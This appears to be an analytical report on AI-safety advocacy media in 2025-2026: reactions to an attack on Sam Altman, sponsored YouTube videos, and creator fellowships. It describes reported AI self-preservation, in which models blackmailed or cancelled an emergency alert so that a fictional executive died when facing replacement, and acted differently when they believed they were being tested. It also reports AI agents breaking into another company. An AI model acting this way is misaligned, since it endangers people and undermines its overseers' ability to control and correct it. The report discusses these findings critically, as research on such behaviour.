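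The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Spider's Web's *OpenAI po ataku na Altmana* (2026) reports that he called part of the debate irresponsible and said such ideas have consequences. He also criticised people who promise an AI paradise and admitted that the industry explains AI's benefits poorly.

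OpenAI's leaders pointed to different culprits. Altman wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", referring to a critical article about him. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) identifies the article as a New Yorker investigation of his conduct and calls his suggestion of a link to the attack unsubstantiated. The suspect's family said he had mental health problems. The suspect's reading history doesn't show why he acted, and thousands of other people bought the same book without attacking anyone.

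The groups under suspicion immediately condemned the attack. PauseAI, whose online forum the suspect had joined, said that violence was contrary to everything it stood for and that his posts had not been aggressive. It acknowledged that some of his activity had disappeared when it blocked his account, which Lehane considered significant.

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accepts that these statements are sincere but argues that they avoid the real difficulty, which is why anyone who believes everyone is about to die would stop at writing articles. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, answers that violence is immoral even when it works, and that in practice nothing harms the cause more. The second argument applies even to someone who cares only about consequences. Mowshowitz still thinks extinction is likely, and he admits that it will get harder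 to convey how bad the situation is without encouraging threats.

The Dossier also described an incident two days later as a second attempt on Altman's home, but an OpenAI spokesperson had told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman.

The political campaign against "doomers" went beyond the response to one attack. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and political groups backed by OpenAI, Meta and allies of President Trump accused safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Kokotajlo replied that advocates aren't warning about AI to help AI companies. He thought the bigger risk was that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt those companies. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI fairness nonprofit, said that money on both sides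 had polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights.

### What the summer of 2026 changed

Later events made the earlier warnings harder to dismiss. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The security commentator Kayyem (2026) wrote that Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had ruined that weekend for her, because the destruction of the species seemed "imminent and unstoppable". A year earlier, reviewers had treated this view as an unusual opinion held by Yudkowsky and Soares.

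The breach is most relevant to *AI 2027*'s prediction that AI agents would become good hackers by late 2025. In early 2026 its authors still weren't sure how well such systems could hack without human help, but there was much less doubt after July.

The breach shows that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody wanted, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, as the book's title claims. It also fits part of Collier's case, since people survived the failure and could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from today's systems won't apply to a superintelligence, and the breach can't settle whether they're right. It doesn't confirm the rapid takeoff in AI 2027 or its year either. Amodei's appeal is good evidence that the head of a leading company is worried, but he could be mistaken.

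The warnings may have gained more credibility than the people who first gave them. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) responded to Coxon's resignation with a long attack on the community around Yudkowsky, alleging abusive experiments, race science and sympathy for autocracy. He argued that this history matters now that members of that community want the public to trust them on AI. Such conduct, where it happened, could easily affect their credibility even though it wouldn't make an argument about superintelligence false, because most people can't check the argument themselves and have to decide whom to trust.

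### Why two cases can't establish cause

These cases don't show that a stark title attracts attention or that putting a year in the title causes trouble. Any of several other factors could explain much of the attention. Yudkowsky already had a large following, the book had a commercial publisher, and both works came out while AI was improving quickly and constantly in the news. *AI 2027* was also free online, and many other people covered it in articles and videos.

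The two works are also included here because they succeeded, so they can't show how often alarming titles fail. Nobody knows how many readers the bolder titles gained, or whether the headlines about a delayed apocalypse would still have appeared if Kokotajlo had called his scenario "What Superintelligence Looks Like" and Yudkowsky and Soares had put "might" in their title.

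## Case reports: sponsored videos and training for creators

Campaign groups without a following like Eliezer Yudkowsky's can pay creators with an audience or train people who might build one. Campaigners did a lot of both in 2025 and 2026. The view counts can be huge, but viewers have to work out whether a familiar creator is giving an opinion or a sponsor's message.

### Paying for someone else's audience

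ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that had drawn 1.8 million views by April 2026, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Another of the group's paid collaborations had drawn 1.6 million views, while everything on its own channel had drawn about 8,000 in total.

The story doesn't give the price of the episode. In Marcus Abramovitch's comparison with advertising, a promoted YouTube view cost about 3 cents, so 1.8 million of them would cost about $54,000. If ControlAI paid that much for the episode, it probably got a better deal than advertising, because a promoted view lasted only 15 seconds and most SciShow viewers presumably chose to watch.

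One of ControlAI's collaborations is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You," and the trick is emailing a politician. The word "could" makes the title defensible, but the claim is still a stretch given how many emails ControlAI's British campaign needed to win a single signature.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives grants to creators. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, FLI seeks creators who already have a following, especially those who would make AI safety a regular subject. In September 2026 it gave priority to content on the industry's "race-to-replace", on harmful incidents and on losing control of AI. These are reasonable subjects, but applicants can easily guess which conclusions FLI would like, because the same page describes AI companies as "recklessly racing unchecked".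 FLI has also funded work outside social media through its *AI Narrative Project* (2026), a $250,000 grant to interest storytellers in covering AI safety in the mass media.

Some of the videos these groups sponsor explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving oddly, without mentioning the more alarming possibility of extinction.

### The Frame Fellowship

Austin Chen, who worked with Abramovitch on the cost-effectiveness estimate, later co-founded a training programme for creators, the Frame Fellowship. Mox had already proposed a similar programme, a three-month course for 20 people, and called it "attention arbitrage" because a dollar seemed to buy so much watching time. Frame's first 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, spent eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March 2026. According to *The Frame Fellowship*, the programme covered flights,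 housing, meals and production resources and paid a stipend.

In return, 60% of what the fellows made during those weeks had to be about AI's impact on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. This left them room to cover the subjects their followers had come for. Janet Oganah, for example, mostly posts about AI and work on TikTok. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora. ControlAI could hardly reach them through its own channel, and Oganah thinks they might not otherwise hear from AI safety people at all.

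Frame's co-founder reported in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated seven million views. The average is about 27,000 views per piece, though a few hits probably account for much of the total. Many of the fellows also increased their reach and audience between twofold and twelvefold. These growth figures are less impressive than they sound because small accounts can multiply easily; a creator who goes from 500 followers to 6,000 has grown twelvefold but still has a small audience.

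After Frame's programme, 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from groups such as FLI, ControlAI and Seismic. This figure shows that the groups paying for AI safety videos liked Frame's graduates, but it doesn't measure what viewers learned. The co-founder doesn't report the programme's cost or any check on the videos' accuracy.

The co-founder's first lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning that fellows should make more videos, test more ideas and get feedback faster. This is sensible advice for beginners, who can't control which video becomes a hit, but a donor still needs to know the outcomes. *Meet the Fellows* announced a second cohort of 14, chosen from hundreds of applicants and due to run from August to November 2026. With so many applicants, Frame could compare its fellows with people it almost accepted to find out how many fellows would have made popular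 AI videos anyway.

### What the "murder" title described

Drew Spartz told the story of his "murder" title at an event marking the end of Frame's first fellowship. New creators will probably remember that a flop became a hit after he changed one word, so the experiment behind it deserves a close look.

Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated companies. The main result, described in Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, was that most models turned to blackmail or other misconduct when they faced replacement or a threat to their goals. The "murder" came from a separate, deliberately extreme scenario in which an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have brought help. Most models cancelled it when the executive planned to replace them and had aims that conflicted with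 theirs.

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that never did. The executive was fictional. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and said it didn't expect anyone to set up current models that way.

The word "murder" is more defensible than it sounds. Salib, a law professor, uses it himself, although he says he isn't claiming that the models have true intentions. The result also appeared in more than one model. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* reports that the instructions explicitly forbade misuse of the power to cancel alerts, which makes the models' behaviour more worrying.

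The title is still mainly a true detail that misleads, one of the three ways to be inaccurate. Viewers may take it for the main finding and, worse, think an AI tried to kill a real person. A title such as "Most AIs let a man die in this test" would have kept the alarming result without leading viewers to think the man was real.

The opening of the video seems to have been worse. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown* is apparently the video's source list, though it doesn't name Spartz. If it is, the narrator claims six seconds in that the researchers "didn't even HINT" at blackmail. That is overconfident, because the researchers themselves thought they might have nudged the model by placing the important facts next to each other. At 16 seconds, the narrator says that an AI "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee", which is false because there was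 no employee. The narrator first mentions an experiment at 39 seconds, by which time some viewers will have left.

The rest of the script is more careful. It includes the finding that telling a model not to use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37%. It also gives Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate as 55% when it believed the situation was real, but only 6.5% when it believed it was in a test. People who watched for ten minutes could learn a lot about the experiment, but the misleading parts come at the start, where they affect the most people.

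In the discussion of *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos*, one commenter noted that many creators bleep words such as "kill" because they think YouTube's algorithm penalises violence. Spartz's success also casts doubt on this belief, since at least one video with "murder" in its title apparently did very well.

Jeffrey Ladish gave the same fellows a better example. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and he says they immediately want to hear more. His sentence is as alarming as Spartz's title, but "I think" and "might" make clear that it is an opinion about something uncertain. Nobody has tested how such a line would do as a title.

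### Plz Don't Kill Us

The founders of the next programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, gave their creators far more freedom. Nearly 60 people moved to Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, for July 2026, according to Transformer's article of the same name. Aella, a writer and sex worker with a large online following, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, came up with the idea, and MIRI paid part of the cost. The creators lived there rent-free but had to leave if they failed to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight each day.

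The videos could be about anything, as long as they weren't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. The organisers repeatedly told people they didn't have to mention AI. They hoped that creators who posted about their own interests would build loyal audiences and might later choose to talk about AI.

| | Frame, first cohort | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight weeks | One month |
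| Creators | 11 | Nearly 60 |
| Rule about subjects | 60% on AI's impact on society | None |
| Output | More than 260 pieces | Up to about 1,800 videos, if nobody missed a day |
| Views | More than 7 million, by Frame's estimate | More than 6 million for one video |

An organiser called keltan, who also works for MIRI, hoped the programme would get more "views per dollar" than advertising. Winsome Marketing, a marketing company's blog, reports that the programme had raised about 60% of its $800,000 funding goal. At 3 cents per promoted view, $800,000 would buy about 27 million views and the amount raised would buy about 16 million. Most of the fellows didn't go viral, so the programme may well not have beaten advertising.

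Views per dollar is also a strange measure for a programme that lets people post about anything. The most popular video on its feed was a joke about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend, and by keltan's measure it counts for more than any video about AI that the fellows made.

The clearest success was a TikTok video by Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, debunking false claims about how much water data centres use. It got more than six million views and 800,000 likes. An influential essay by Andy Masley on the same subject got 452 likes, though likes on different platforms aren't really comparable. NessAiver then posted a second video with more nuance, so the first probably left something out. Still, the first shows that a video which makes AI look *less* harmful than people think can be extremely popular. It may also have helped his credibility, because people who worry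 about AI don't expect its critics to defend data centres. But one hit by a skilled creator is weak evidence of how well corrections usually do.

The message about extinction spread through the house anyway. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one arguing against taking existential risk seriously, although Fernandez said he would have encouraged one. The fellows may have found the arguments convincing, but nearly all those interviewed had applied because of Aella, they met visiting AI safety experts such as Yudkowsky, and Fernandez recognised that people have "some incentive to agree" with whoever runs a programme. Creators who disagreed could post about something else, so the lack of opposing videos doesn't prove that everyone was persuaded.

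The organisers also risked their reputation. They put a deliberately offensive question on the application form, partly to show that they had no public relations department. During the month, guests at a "torture potluck" held at Lighthaven queued to try waterboarding. Fernandez said the organisers only learned about this afterwards. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* reported that commenters began raising concerns after the musician Grimes, one of the mentors, promoted the programme. Journalists and opponents would know about all this, even though viewers of a 15-second clip would not.

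When Transformer published its article, the organisers had not yet done a full review but had already invited applications for next time. No independent evaluation of Plz Don't Kill Us or Frame seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### The charge of manufactured support

When applications for Plz Don't Kill Us opened, the investor Marc Andreessen called AI doomerism's inner circle a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had just finished running an eight-week course for content creators, which puts him in a poor position to make the charge but doesn't refute it.

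Most of the fellows were unconcerned. One, Camden, agreed that the programme fitted "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, said artists have always needed resources, and that audiences respond to the work whether or not somebody paid for it. This is a good defence of training musicians, but a weaker one of training people to spread a political message. Listeners can judge a song without knowing who paid for it, but viewers who hear that AI could kill everyone can't easily check the claim and have to rely partly on the speaker's independence.

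Calling the programmes fake goes too far, though, because their backers are public, the fellows agreed to appear in the press, and most Americans were already worried about AI. Transformer considers astroturfing a distraction, though its publisher also runs a fellowship that trains journalists to cover AI. It argues that the real weakness is political, because most people who are angry about AI resent Silicon Valley for imposing it on them, and a group of Berkeley libertarians can't easily lead that revolt. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, advised the organisers to lose control of the narrative, but doubted that they would "let go of being right".

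The organisers' long-term plan is harder to defend than their funding. They want to be on friendly terms with creators who become famous, and keltan said that if the organisers ever need to call on those creators, "then we can". Even if a creator who does them a favour in 2028 sincerely agrees with them, the creator's followers would still want to know how the relationship began.

Hank Green's reply to the Post was more reassuring. He said he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He himself leaned towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI's sponsorship evidently hadn't changed his opinion. But someone who watched only the sponsored episode might assume he agreed with the sponsor. Stating his own view in the episode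 would have been fairer to viewers and would probably have made him more credible.

### Disclosure and borrowed trust

YouTube shows a notice at the start of a video if the creator reports a paid promotion, according to Google's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements*. The disclosure rule covers commercial relationships that might have influenced the content. It fits the SciShow episode well. But its definitions mostly refer to companies, advertisers and products, so a month's free housing from a nonprofit is harder to classify, especially if the creator first posts about AI three months later.

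FLI goes further and requires every creator it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits the platform. The house rules that Transformer lists for Plz Don't Kill Us don't mention disclosure. As a result, viewers are more likely to learn that a group paid for one episode, the simplest arrangement, than to learn about training, housing and friendships, which could influence a creator for years.

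Disclosure probably has drawbacks for sponsors and creators. In 2020 Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled experiments on sponsored content and found that disclosure made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, and less favourable towards the brand and the source. Those experiments were mainly about product advertising. People may be more forgiving of a nonprofit that wants AI regulation than of a company selling a product, or less forgiving because the subject is political. A useful experiment would show people the same AI video with no label, with a label naming ControlAI, and with a label that also explained what ControlAI wants.

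Even a disclosed sponsorship can provoke suspicion. *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, a critic's video about a SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI, called the episode's message "industry propaganda" that distracts people from disinformation and other present harms. That is an odd description of ControlAI, which wants to stop AI companies from building superintelligence, and the evidence that talk of extinction distracts people is weak. Still, the critic could investigate ControlAI only because the sponsorship was disclosed.

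A sponsor also depends on how the creator behaves after the video is published. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Green had apologised for using AI in a video script and planned to make less content. Fans had become suspicious when he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often use. The apology was about his own work, not ControlAI's message, but some viewers will now trust him less on AI in particular, including in an episode ControlAI paid for months earlier.
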